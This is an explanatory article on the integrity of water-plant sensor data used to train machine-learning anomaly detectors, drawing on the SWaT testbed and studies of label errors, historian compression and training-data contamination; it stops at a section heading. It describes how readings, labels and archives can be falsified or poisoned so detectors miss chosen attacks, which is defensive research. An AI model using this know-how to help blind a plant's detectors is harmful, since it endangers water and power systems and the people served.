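# The Integrity of Industrial Sensor Data Used to Train Machine-Learning Models

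## From a plant sensor to a training set

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and machines that runs a physical process such as water treatment or power generation. Sensors measure the process, and controllers use the measurements to adjust actuators, such as pumps and valves, that change the process. Most plants store the measurements in a time-stamped database called a historian. Engineers now train machine-learning models on this data for tasks such as predicting when a machine will need repair or raising an alarm when the plant behaves unusually.

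A model trained on plant sensor data is only as reliable as the recorded readings. An attacker can falsify those readings before they reach the model, and routine storage and merging can also corrupt them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers both dangers with the phrase "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning".

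### The SWaT testbed

Much of the measured evidence comes from one room-sized plant in Singapore. Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021) point out in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* that companies rarely share their records and that nobody can safely attack a working refinery to see what its sensors do. So researchers build scaled-down plants, or testbeds. The Singapore plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), cleans about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages. Raw water enters a tank, receives chemicals, passes through ultrafiltration membranes, loses its remaining chlorine under ultraviolet lamps, goes through reverse osmosis and ends in a tank of treated water.

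For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran a water treatment plant day and night for 11 days in December 2015 and recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second, which gave 946,722 rows. They left the plant alone for seven days and launched 36 attacks over the remaining four. Of these attacks, 26 targeted just one sensor or actuator each. In one attack, they tried to make the raw-water tank overflow by shutting off the pump that empties it and holding its level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes.

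Goh and colleagues' description of this data set mistakenly lists one level transmitter, LIT-401, as an actuator. This error probably explains why *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) counts 24 sensors and 27 actuators, while Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, count 25 and 26. The number of attacks also varies between sources, with SUTD's own dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, giving 41. Despite these discrepancies, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) still ranks the data set among the most widely used benchmarks in the field.

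### The path of one reading

An imaginary tank has walls 1,200 mm high and a floor area of one square metre, so each millimetre of depth is one litre of water. At 14:03:07 the water is 642 mm deep.

A sensor above the surface times an echo, and a transmitter turns the result into an electric current, from 4 milliamperes for an empty tank to 20 for a full one. Our 642 mm becomes 12.56 milliamperes. Foam can return the echo too early, and calibration drifts with age. Scaling errors are harder to spot. If a technician has configured the receiving end for a 1,000 mm tank, it converts the same current to 535 mm, which is wrong but plausible. Anyone who can walk up to the tank can also tamper with the instrument, and Mustafa and colleagues include physical tampering among the things an attacker of SWaT could do.

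The current arrives at a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs a stored program and switches pumps and valves. When the connection fails, a controller may go on using the last value it received, and the record then shows a constant tank level. Worse, an intruder on the link between sensor and controller can falsify the reading. Mustafa and colleagues write the false reading as ȳₖ = yₖ + δₖ, where yₖ is the true measurement at time k and δₖ is the amount the attacker adds. Many industrial protocols have no encryption or authentication, as Conti and colleagues found, so the controller often cannot tell ȳₖ from yₖ. An engineer with permission to reprogram the controller could get the same result by changing one scaling constant.

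If someone falsifies a water-level reading before it reaches the controller, both the plant's behavior and the record change. The controller starts and stops pumps based on the false level, and the archive fills with genuine readings of a process that is responding to it. If the reading is falsified after the controller, only the data is corrupted. Operators are much less likely to notice this because the plant runs normally.

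The reading passes from the controller to the supervisory system (SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition), which displays it to operators, and then to the historian. Plants commonly filter measurements to remove noise before storing them, and compress runs of unchanging values to save space, according to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation. Filtering can also flatten a brief real disturbance. A database administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can deliberately alter stored readings. The security guide for manufacturers from NIST, the US standards institute (Special Publication 1800-10), has separate test scenarios for altered historian data and manipulated sensor data. NIST lists nation states, common criminals and insiders among those with a motive.

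An analyst then exports the data. For SWaT, Goh and colleagues wrote the data from each sensor or actuator to its own file, dropped three fields named "questionable", "annotated" and "substituted" as redundant, and merged the rest into one table. In a working plant, those fields could be the only sign that a reading was doubtful or that somebody had replaced it. Export also gives more people access to the data. The usual reference design for plants, the Purdue model, puts a buffer zone between the control network and the office network and requires all traffic between them to pass through it, but Conti and colleagues report that real plants rarely comply. Once the file is on a laptop or a contractor's cloud account, the historian's access controls no longer protect it. CISA tells plant owners to find out who, including vendors, can view or modify their data.

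Few models are trained on the raw export. Scripts first resample it to a common interval and align sensors whose clocks disagree, and our 642 mm reading may disappear in the process. A one-minute average combines sixty one-second readings, so a 60 mm error in one of them changes the average by only 1 mm. If the script wrongly shifts the level column by 30 seconds relative to the flow column, every value stays the same but each level is paired with the wrong flow, and whoever maintains the script can do this deliberately with one line of code.

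The next step is to label each row as normal or attack. Goh and colleagues did this by hand, using a log of when each attack began and ended. But a plant does not recover as soon as an attack stops. After the 12 minutes at 700 mm, the tank's readings took nearly two hours to settle, so labels based on the attack's start and end times mark most of that disturbance as normal. The log is also a convenient target for tampering. At one row a second, moving the end of an attack ten minutes earlier in the log relabels 600 rows without changing any readings.

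Last, somebody divides the rows into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which researchers use to measure its performance. Often there is also a validation set for adjusting settings. *DAICS* (2020), a paper on a deep-learning detector, splits the SWaT data by date, with the seven normal days for training and the four attack days for testing. The alternative, a random split, can put neighbouring moments in different sets, a flaw that Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in part of their own experiment in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. If the model trains on our tank at 14:03:07 and is tested on it at 14:03:08, the test nearly repeats the training data. Someone who chooses which days go in each set can make a model look better than it is without falsifying anything, and if corruption reaches both sets, the test may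 not reveal the harm it does.

### Poisoning and contamination

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Contamination is the broader term for the presence of wrong or wrongly labelled records in training data, whether by accident or intent. Under these definitions, CISA's "inadvertent data poisoning" is contamination. The distinction matters for finding who was responsible but much less for the model, since 600 mislabelled rows have the same effect whether someone mislabelled them deliberately or by mistake. Ozbek and colleagues describe two practical routes to contamination. Attack records can enter a supposedly normal archive through missing labels, misaligned event windows or careless merging of exports. Alternatively, a compromised historian or a faulty script can alter normal records without changing their number.

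NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs. At a water plant, availability poisoning would make a detector so erratic that operators would switch it off. Targeted poisoning would leave the detector working well on pumps, filters and chemical dosing but unable to detect one event, such as an overflow of the raw-water tank on a night the attacker has chosen.

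General damage to a model is usually noticeable because, as NIST notes, the usual performance scores fall. A single blind spot barely changes an average score, so an ordinary test may miss it unless the test set happens to include the event it affects. These categories are less distinct in practice. NIST classifies an attack on plant detectors that retrain on operating data as an availability attack, although its purpose is to let particular later attacks through.

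### Four kinds of physical limit

Some false readings are physically impossible, so they can be rejected without a trained model. A known boundary condition is a physical limit or relation, fixed in advance, that true readings must satisfy. The table shows four kinds of boundary condition applied to the example tank, whose inlet and outlet each carry at most one litre per second.

| Kind | What it constrains | Example |
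|---|---|---|
| Range | The values a reading can take | The level cannot be below 0 or above 1,200 mm. |
| Rate of change | How fast a reading can move | The level cannot rise or fall by more than 1 mm per second. |
| Balance | Inflow minus outflow equals change in volume | With 0.8 litres per second coming in and 0.3 going out, the level must rise by 0.5 mm per second. |
| Actuator coupling | A machine's state and its effect | When the outlet pump has stopped, the outlet passes no flow. |

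In mathematics, a boundary condition is a value fixed at the edge of a region, such as the temperature at each end of a pipe. It picks out one solution of a differential equation from the many possible. Engineers use the term more loosely, for any rule that the readings must obey at every moment. The balance in the table, dV/dt = q_in − q_out, is a boundary condition in this looser sense, but a mathematician would call it the differential equation itself.

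A physical check tests whether recorded data satisfies these conditions. For the balance, one computes

r = A(h₂ − h₁) − (q_in − q_out)Δt

where A is the tank's floor area, h₁ and h₂ are the levels at the start and end of an interval Δt, and the two q's are the average flows in that interval. The result r is the residual, the amount by which the readings fail to satisfy the relation. Over ten seconds at the flows in the table, the tank should gain 5 litres. If the level record shows a gain of 2, the residual is −3 litres. Real meters are noisy, so r is almost never exactly zero, and the engineer must decide on a tolerance, the largest residual to accept as ordinary measurement error (there are formal statistical tests for this).

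The four kinds differ a good deal in power. *DAICS* describes a SWaT attack, also meant to cause an overflow, in which a level reading fell by 0.5 mm per second for seven minutes. If the same attack started with the example tank at 642 mm, the reading would end at 432 mm, well inside the range, and never move faster than 1 mm per second. The balance would expose the attack. If inflow and outflow were equal, the level reading would show a loss of 210 litres that the flow readings could not explain. This check works only if both flow meters exist and their readings are genuine.

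A failed check does not prove that anyone falsified the data. In the first half hour of SWaT's original normal recording, the tank's level changes with no measured flow in or out because the operators were draining it. The readings were genuine, but the balance had no term for the drain, which left a residual. SUTD later issued a version without that half hour.

### How an anomaly detector learns

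An anomaly detector learns its rules from data. Plants produce many normal records but very few attack records, so many detectors are trained on normal data only. The detector summarises normal behaviour and scores each new row by how badly it fits that summary. The summary can be as simple as a store of past rows, with the score being the new row's distance to the nearest few.

An autoencoder is a neural network that does this by compression. It takes in one row, say 44 readings from the same second, compresses them into fewer numbers in a narrow middle layer, and estimates the original 44 from those. Training adjusts the network until the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original row and the estimate, is small on normal data. Compression is possible because normal readings move together. When the outlet pump runs, for example, the outlet flow rises and the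 level tends to fall, so a few numbers are enough to recover the rest. A row in which the pump is off and the outlet flow is high breaks this pattern. The network was not trained on such rows, so the error is large, and the detector raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Some versions work on stretches of time, and one of the versions Ozbek and colleagues tested reconstructs 30 consecutive rows at once.

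Ozbek and colleagues fitted the network to normal data only, but they chose the threshold using a validation set that contained labelled attacks, so labelling mistakes can affect the threshold as well.

The network is trained to reconstruct whatever is labelled "normal", so if the training set includes attack rows under that label, its error on similar attacks can fall below the threshold. The rule behind a physical check avoids this problem because the floor area of a tank does not depend on recorded data. However, the check's tolerance can still be wrong if an engineer sets it from residuals in contaminated records.

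Researchers score detectors by counting two kinds of mistake, missed attacks and false alarms. If a test set has 1,000 rows, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 rows, 60 of them correctly, then it has missed 40 attacks and raised 30 false alarms.

- Recall is the share of attack rows that the detector flags: 60 / 100 = 0.60.
- The false-negative rate is the share it misses: 40 / 100 = 0.40. It always equals one minus recall.
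- Precision is the share of flagged rows that really are attacks: 60 / 90 ≈ 0.67.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.63. It is high only when both are high.

Accuracy, the share of all rows that the detector classifies correctly, would be 93% in this example, despite the 40 missed attack rows. Accuracy is just as misleading on SWaT. Mustafa and colleagues count 449,919 rows in the file from the four attack days, of which 53,900 are attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would have 88% accuracy and zero recall.

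## Errors introduced by storing, averaging and aligning readings

Most data historians are designed to discard some readings. Storage was once expensive, and recording an unchanging tank level every second for an hour would produce 3,600 identical rows. When an analyst later requests one row per second, the software uses a rule to fill in the missing rows.

### What a historian keeps and what it fills in

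The software that collects readings for the historian is usually the first to discard some of them. Under exception reporting, it passes on a new value only if that value differs from the last one sent by more than a set amount. Control Global's *When real time data that isn't real* describes a minimum change of 1% as a setting that plants keep out of habit. For the 1,200 mm example tank, 1% is 12 mm, so if the level rises by 0.5 mm per second, the historian receives a value only every 24 seconds. Carrying the last value forward turns the steady rise into steps that lag the actual level by an average of 12 seconds.

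Swinging-door compression then thins the incoming readings, replacing a run of them with a straight line for as long as the line stays close to them. Suppose the last stored level is 500 mm at minute 0 and the engineer has set a threshold of 5 mm. Two lines, called doors, pivot at 505 and 495 mm. As readings arrive, each door swings outward just far enough to keep them all between the two, and it never swings back. After readings of 502, 499 and 503 mm, the doors still converge. A reading of 515 mm at minute 4 raises the upper door's slope to 2.5 mm per minute, while the lower door's slope is 2, so the doors now diverge. The algorithm stores the previous reading, 503 mm at minute 3, discards the 502 and the 499, and starts again from the stored reading.

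An analyst who requests the missing minutes gets 501 and 502, interpolated along a straight line between the readings of 500 and 503. The mean of the four values rises from 501 to 501.5 because the line joins two individual readings, including their noise, rather than running through the middle of the group. The variance halves, from 2.5 to 1.25.

Linear interpolation also calculates each missing value partly from the next reading, so a model trained on interpolated history learns from values that a live system would not yet have. It can also record a pump as half on between "off" and "on" readings, even though the pump has no such state.

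### Measured effects of compression

In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) tested swinging-door compression on three uncompressed flow records from BP. Each record was nearly three hours long, with a reading every ten seconds. One oscillated about once every 20 readings, one jumped between levels because of a sticking valve, and one was close to random noise. The researchers compressed each record by increasing factors (original size divided by compressed size), then rebuilt it by interpolation.

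Even light compression changed the mean and reduced the variance. The mean shifted by only a small percentage of the standard deviation, but engineers who balance flows to find leaks often look for shifts that small. At a compression factor of ten, the rebuilt first record missed some oscillations because a typical straight segment was longer than half a cycle. Compression distorted the sticking-valve record the least.

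Compression also created patterns that the plant had not produced. A test for non-linearity, which engineers use to find faulty valves, classed the oscillating and random records as linear at compression factors up to three but as non-linear at a factor of four. A plant relying on that result could send technicians to healthy valves. The Harris index, which rates control quality from 0 (the best achievable) to 1 (poor), rose for all three records because straight lines are easier to predict than noise. The discarded part of each signal was also correlated with the part that remained, so compression had removed more than noise.

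Thornhill and colleagues advise using only data compressed by a factor of three or less, and using even that data with caution. When they examined 21 variables from a data historian at Celanese Canada, only five met this limit, the highest factor was 93.8, and the original readings could not be recovered.

An analyst can detect compression from the exported data alone. The second difference, yᵢ₊₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, is zero along a straight line, so linear interpolation between stored points produces runs of zeros, which are rare in noisy measurements. If n of N rows have a second difference of zero, the compression factor is about N/(N − n). For example, ten rows rebuilt from four stored points contain six such zeros, which gives a factor of 2.5. The estimate is too low if the export interval is longer than the original sampling interval. If a historian kept 5 of 120 ten-second readings, the true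 factor is 24, but an export at one-minute intervals has only 20 rows, so the estimate is about 4.

These measurements are more than twenty years old, and some historians were already moving to uncompressed storage at the time. More recent evidence is anecdotal. The blog post *PI Historian compression is eating your averages* reports that average bearing temperatures at a mining site were 2–4 degrees wrong and attributes the error to compression. This kind of error is easy to reproduce. Suppose a bearing stays at 60 °C for 50 minutes and then fluctuates around 80 °C for ten, and the historian stores two points from the first period and ten from the second. A plain average of the stored points is 76.7 °C, while weighting each value by the time it covers gives the correct average of 63.3 °C.

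For an anomaly detector, the lost variance is probably the more serious problem. A detector trained on a smoothed archive has had no exposure to ordinary noise, so it might well raise an alarm at that noise when connected to the live signal.

### Averages, conversions and clocks

Suppose water leaves the example tank at a steady 30 litres per minute, while a pump adds 60 litres per minute for ten minutes and then stops for ten. If the level is 500 mm when the pump starts, it rises to 800 mm and falls back three times an hour.

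In hourly means, every row shows an inflow of 30, an outflow of 30 and a level of 650 mm, so the 300-litre swing disappears. In one-minute rows, the inflow and the change in level have a correlation of exactly 1, but in hourly rows neither varies, so a model cannot learn how they are related. Averaging can also hide a safety risk. An hourly mean level of 1,040 mm seems safe in a 1,200 mm tank, but with this pump the level peaks at 1,190 mm. Keeping each hour's minimum and maximum alongside the mean would preserve the swing.

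Averaging can create a false pattern as well as hide a real one. Fifteen-minute means of the same inflow repeat the sequence 40, 40, 20, 20, which shows a one-hour cycle that does not occur in the plant.

Averaging over short windows does much less harm when the events of interest are long. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) keeps one SWaT row in ten and calls this standard practice, citing an earlier detector whose performance hardly changed under downsampling. The shortest SWaT attacks last two minutes, according to *DAICS*, so ten-second steps still leave about a dozen rows per attack. But a ten-second median would completely remove a disturbance lasting three or four seconds.

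Averaging readings before a non-linear conversion can give a different result from averaging them afterwards. Many flow meters measure the difference in pressure across a narrowing in the pipe, and the flow is proportional to the square root of that difference. If the difference is 0 for half the time and 100 for the other half, the roots are 0 and 10 and their mean is 5. Averaging the pressure differences first gives 50, whose root is 7.07, an overestimate of 41%. On a meter where 100 corresponds to 60 litres per minute, a true average of 30 litres per minute becomes 42.4. The error shrinks quickly as the signal gets steadier, and is about 0.1% when the difference alternates between 90 and 110.

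Ordinary unit conversions are linear and do less damage. Recording litres as US gallons divides every value by 3.785 and leaves correlations unchanged. Many training scripts happen to cancel the mistake when they rescale the data. Ozbek and colleagues, for example, rescale with the minimum and maximum of the training set, so a column that is in the wrong unit throughout ends up with the same numbers as a correct one. This does not correct a unit that changes partway, perhaps because somebody replaced a meter between the training and test periods. The pump's 60 litres per minute is then recorded as 15.9, and the machine appears to be running at about a quarter of its capacity.

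Suppose the level readings in the tank record are time-stamped one minute late. The values are all correct, but the first row after each pump start pairs full inflow with a level that is still falling, and the first row after each stop pairs zero inflow with a rising level. In each of these two rows out of every twenty, the mass balance is off by 60 litres. The correlation between inflow and change in level drops from 1 to 0.8. If the time stamps are five minutes late, the correlation is zero. If they are ten minutes late, it is −1, and the tank appears to fill whenever the pump is off.

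Such offsets can remain after an attempt to remove them. Conti and colleagues describe a recording of network traffic from a university's heating and ventilation system. The people who made the recording synchronised the clocks at two recording points over the network, but this was not accurate enough, so they had to calculate a further correction from test messages they sent at intervals.

### How much faulty inputs cost a forecast

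Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, measured how errors of this sort affect models that predict future readings. They used four sets of hourly data: air quality in Beijing, one wind turbine, an electricity transformer and 862 road-traffic sensors. Each model received 96 hours of history. For the air-quality and turbine data it predicted one quantity over the next six hours, and for the transformer and traffic data it predicted every channel over the next 96 hours. They split the data by date, using 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

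The researchers trained and chose the models on unaltered data. They then corrupted the test histories with one fault at a time, at strengths from zero to the maximum in the table, but did not change the values to be predicted. Any extra prediction error therefore comes from the fault. For each fault, the last column of the table gives a comparable error in a plant archive.

| Fault | Strongest setting | Comparable archive error |
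|---|---|---|
| Drift | Offset of 0.75 standard deviations | Ageing calibration |
| Attenuation | Swings at a quarter of their size | Heavy smoothing |
| Noise | Random noise of 1 standard deviation | Electrical interference |
| Spike | One reading out by 7.5 standard deviations | Transmission error |
| Time stretch | Resampling by a factor of 5 over half the window | Wrong time base |
| Time compression | Resampling by a factor of 0.1, then the last value repeated | Wrong time base |
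| Stuck sensor | One value for the whole window | Exception reporting or a lost connection |
| Missing data | A gap of half the window in all channels | Historian outage |

Each model's score is its mean squared error under the worst of the eight faults, divided by its error without the fault. A score of 2 means that the error has doubled. The simplest forecast for the wind turbine, which repeats the last known value, scored 1.32 because its error rose from 0.389 to 0.514.

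The model with the lowest error on unaltered data was often not the best one under faults. The model PatchTST had the lowest error on unaltered traffic data, 0.453, against 0.575 for ModernTCN, but ModernTCN was more accurate when each model faced its worst fault. Rescaling each window by its own mean and spread lowered the average error on unaltered traffic data by 0.063 but raised the worst-fault score by 0.267. No remedy worked on every dataset. Training on related faults helped consistently with the traffic data, but with the turbine and air-quality data it helped or hurt depending on the random starting point.

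The most damaging fault depends on the task. Noise was generally worst for the two forecasts of a single quantity, and stuck or missing readings were generally worst for the other two. Windmann and colleagues then cut the electrical transformer task from all seven channels to oil temperature alone, still forecasting 96 hours ahead. The worst fault changed from stuck or missing readings to wrong values for all seven models.

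The benchmark uses standard fault strengths chosen for comparison and does not estimate how often such faults occur in a working plant. It also measures the harm to models trained on unaltered data. A model trained on a corrupted archive might do worse, or might adapt to faults that are still present when it is used. All four data sets are hourly, so they cannot capture anything like the tank's 20-minute cycle.

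### Defects in the SWaT recording

Faults in a popular data set carry over into the research that uses it. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection and found that their evaluations used 1.3 data sets on average, which means few results on SWaT are also checked on another data set.

Some of SWaT's defects are in the labels. Conti and colleagues report that its makers marked rows as "Attack" from the moment an attack was launched, not from the first change in the plant's behaviour. According to *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (2018), some attacks have no effect at first, and the effects usually reach other sensors after a delay. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 41 attacks and reports no observable influence on the process for 18 of them. A detector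 that raises no alarm on such rows loses recall even if every reading in them was ordinary. The reverse error, labelling attack records as normal, harms training instead.

A single "attack" label covers very different events. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) compares stretches of attack data from SWaT and two other testbeds and finds more than one class of behaviour, even within a single recording.

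The attack list has errors too. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found one attack whose start and end match no listed event, and another whose stated cause matches no recorded channel. It also found that one attack lasts 598 minutes, while all the others last under 30. At one row a second, that is 35,880 rows, or two thirds of the 53,900 attack rows that Mustafa and colleagues counted. A detector that found only this attack would have a recall of 0.67. To prevent this, the evaluation cut the event to 550 seconds, the average length.

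Readings also differ between the normal week and the attack days, even in normal rows. According to *DAICS*, the analyser AIT201, which measures the water's conductivity, reads between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and between 168 and 267 in the test data. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether the instrument drifted or the water changed. A backup pump, P102, stays in one state throughout the training data but has a second state, also normal, in the test data. A detector that has learned the normal week correctly will raise false alarms in both cases.

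Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, checked every SWaT column for shifts between the training and test data. For each dataset, they plotted the share of readings below each value, then measured the area between the two curves. The level of the raw-water tank hardly differed, but many other columns differed greatly. In BATADAL, a simulated water network, the curves were close for all columns but one, so a method that works on simulated data may fail on a real plant. They dropped the unstable columns, which reduces false alarms but leaves the detector unable to detect attacks on those instruments. Choosing the columns by looking at the test data also gives the detector an advantage it would not have in a working plant, where they suggest comparing two halves of the training data instead.

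Other researchers avoid the shift by taking their normal test rows from the end of the normal week, as Ozbek and colleagues do for one of their detectors and *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* does for SWaT. But the attack rows still come from the later days, when AIT201 could read much lower, so a detector might score well just by telling the two periods apart, without recognising any attack. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* also drops the first 2% of the normal record, nearly three hours, as warm-up, whereas SUTD removed only half an hour.

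Merging SWaT's later releases to get more data introduces another inconsistency, because the plant's control logic changed between releases. Conti and colleagues note that this change is undocumented.

### What a mass balance can catch

The mass balance is linear, so it still holds when level, inflow and outflow are averaged over the same interval. The tank's hourly means therefore pass the mass-balance check with a residual of zero, even though averaging has removed the 300-litre swing. The check also fails to detect a clock error shared by all three columns. It can't detect SWaT's late labels or shifted conductivity readings either, because the balance doesn't include labels or conductivity.

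An error in only one column is easier to find. If the script averages the inlet meter's pressures before taking the square root, the hourly record shows 42.4 litres per minute coming in, 30 going out and no change in level. The residual is −746 litres, more than half the tank's capacity. If the inflow column is in US gallons, each minute of pumping leaves a residual of 44 litres. The check correctly detects the unit error, but that error would not have affected a model that rescales its inputs.

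A check catches a late clock only if the resulting error exceeds the tolerance. In the tank example, each second of delay in the level readings, up to a minute, adds one litre of error to two rows per cycle. With a tolerance of 15 litres per one-minute row, a ten-second delay passes and a one-minute delay fails. The pattern of the failures also helps to identify the cause. A delay produces pairs of residuals that cancel over a full cycle. For a one-minute delay, these are −60 litres when the pump starts and +60 when it stops. A leak, or a level reading that someone is steadily lowering, produces residuals that all have the same sign. An analyst who finds the pairs can shift the level column by a minute and see whether they disappear.

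Storage rules can also make genuine readings fail rate-of-change checks. The stepped record from exception reporting jumps by 12 mm within one second, twelve times the tank's maximum rate of change. Compression errors are harder to recognise because they can look like a leak. If compression shifts the average inflow by half a litre per minute, the error accumulates in one direction and puts a running balance out by 720 litres after a day. Thornhill and colleagues therefore recommend calculating balances from uncompressed data.

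If the original data no longer exists, an engineer can widen the tolerance to stop the false alarms, but that also makes the readings easier to falsify. With a tolerance of 15 litres per one-minute row, someone could misstate the tank's contents by up to 900 litres in an hour without any row failing the check.

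## Attack records mistaken for normal data in a water-treatment archive

A detector trained only on normal data learns to accept attack rows mislabeled as normal, even if every reading in the archive is accurate. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues measured the harm by adding SWaT attack rows to the normal training data of eleven detectors. When the added rows equaled 1% of the normal data, four of the five most accurate detectors lost about half or more of their F1 score.

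### How attack rows end up under "normal"

A typing error left 37 of the 449,919 rows in SWaT's attack-day file labelled "A ttack", with a stray space. *Errata* (Inoue, 2021) acknowledges that a research team's scripts treated these rows as normal in some lines of code and as neither normal nor attack in others. The F1 of the team's one-class detector was 0.796 in the original paper and 0.800 on the current version of the data. Precision rose from 0.925 to 0.984. Scoring 37 rows differently could not account for that increase, so the rerun probably differed in other ways too.

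The times in an attack log can also be wrong. In *Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems by Machine Learning using Privileged Information*, Pordelkhaki, Fouad and Josephs compared SWaT's labels with the level readings of the raw-water tank. In attack 3, which raises the reported level by 1 mm per second, the reading starts to climb before the labelled start. In attack 36, which holds the reading too low, the label ends before the reading jumps back. Both errors leave falsified readings labelled "normal". The researchers dropped the doubtful rows and trained six models to recognise attack 36 in network traffic. F1 improved by 5% on average, although part of the gain may have come from an easier test.

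SUTD also corrected a sister data set. According to its *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page, in 2019 it removed unstable periods from the 14-day normal file and issued an attack table with corrected dates. Anyone still using the earlier files has data with the unstable periods and the wrong attack dates. Conti and colleagues suggest a separate label, "System Unstable", for the time a plant needs to recover after an attack.

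Such errors are common outside industry too. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing*, a 2026 paper, reports that 122 of the 259 files in a Yahoo benchmark have anomalies in their training portions.

The amounts of attack data that Ozbek and colleagues added are plausible for a plant archive. The smallest, 1%, is about 2,800 rows, or 46 minutes, and the largest, 10%, is about 27,700 rows. Overlooking the log entry for one 598-minute attack in SWaT would mislabel 35,880 rows.

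### Eleven detectors, before and after

Ten of the eleven detectors score one row at a time. For these, Ozbek and colleagues split 449,919 rows at random, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and trained on the normal rows only. The eleventh, LSTM-AE, is an autoencoder that reads 30 consecutive rows, and its data stayed in time order. The researchers contaminated the training data in three ways:

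- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack rows to the normal rows.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack rows closest to the average normal row.
- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to some of the normal rows and brings in no attack rows.

The study applied each method at 1, 3, 5 and 10% of the normal training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs. Each run was followed by choosing a new alarm threshold on correctly labelled validation rows and scoring the detector on correctly labelled test rows.

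Ozbek and colleagues give exact scores at 1% random injection for four detectors. For the others, the table shows the lowest score possible given their worst loss.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | F1 at 1% random injection | Worst F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Reconstruction error over 30 rows | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Local density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
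| ABOD | Spread of angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one row | 0.867 | at least 0.565 | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest row | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | at least 0.746 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Departure from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | at least 0.768 | 0.045 |
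| Histogram | Rarity of each reading in its own column | 0.771 | at least 0.764 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of rows | 0.754 | at least 0.572 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a row | 0.733 | 0.733 or more | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | at least 0.600 | 0.126 |

The lowest scores for LOF, ABOD and KNN were between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that raised an alarm on every row would score 0.217, because 12.14% of the rows are attacks. Almost all of LSTM-AE's drop in score came at 1%, while the plain autoencoder's score declined gradually and was lowest at 10%.

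The isolation forest performed no worse when its training data contained attack records, but it missed 42% of attack rows even with clean training data, compared with 20% for ABOD. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class SVM as a compromise. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, while KNN took 264 seconds.

### Why a handful of rows can be enough

Suppose normal level readings in the example tank lie between 500 and 800 mm, and an attack holds the reading at 1,000 mm. KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training row, so the attack reading scores about 200. If the training data includes five rows from the same attack, the score drops to nearly zero, however large the archive is. Moving the threshold does not help, because the attack now scores lower than many normal rows. LOF and ABOD also score a row using a small group of neighbours.

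The stable methods summarise the whole archive, so each contaminating row has little effect on the result. If normal levels average 650 mm and 1% of the training rows read 1,000 mm, the mean moves by 3.5 mm. PCA finds the directions in which the columns vary together, and a small share of moderate outliers turns those directions only slightly. In a histogram, a bar holding 1% of the rows is still short next to bars holding 10 or 20%. Each tree in the isolation forest uses 256 rows. At 1% contamination, only two or three of those would be attacks, so a few random cuts still separate them from the rest. The one-class SVM is set to leave about 1% of the training rows outside its boundary.

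This protection holds only if the contaminating rows are ordinary attack records. Earlier data-poisoning research outside industrial settings found that an attacker who chooses rows to shift PCA's directions can do far more harm.

Detectors that compare rows with their neighbours can also tolerate contaminated training data. *COMET* (2026) describes a detector that averages a row's distance to several nearest entries in a memory of training data. When 5, 10 and 25% of the training time steps contained artificial anomalies of four types, its performance held up on four of five data sets. Those anomalies were scattered and varied, so few were probably close to any given anomaly in the test data.

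*IMPACT* (2026) reports the opposite result for training data contaminated with anomalies from the test data at rates of 2 to 10%. The competing detectors increasingly missed test anomalies that resembled the contaminating ones. The contamination's resemblance to later attacks therefore seems to matter at least as much as its amount.

The resemblance is close in the SWaT experiment. Random injection at 1% uses about one in every 20 attack rows. An attack lasting 550 seconds, which is close to the average length if the 598-minute event is left out, would therefore contribute roughly 28 rows. Ozbek and colleagues trained KNN on a random sample of 50,000 rows to save computing time. If they drew that sample after the injection, about five of the 28 rows would remain, and five is the number KNN needs to accept the attack as normal.

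The limited number of attack rows may also explain why similarity-targeted injection did little damage to the neighbour methods at lower rates but much more at 10%. The attack rows closest to the average normal row are probably already hard for detectors to distinguish from normal data, so adding them changes little. But injecting a number of attack rows equal to 10% of the normal training rows uses about 72% of those available, so the selection must include many that look nothing like normal operation.

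### Why the added noise did so little

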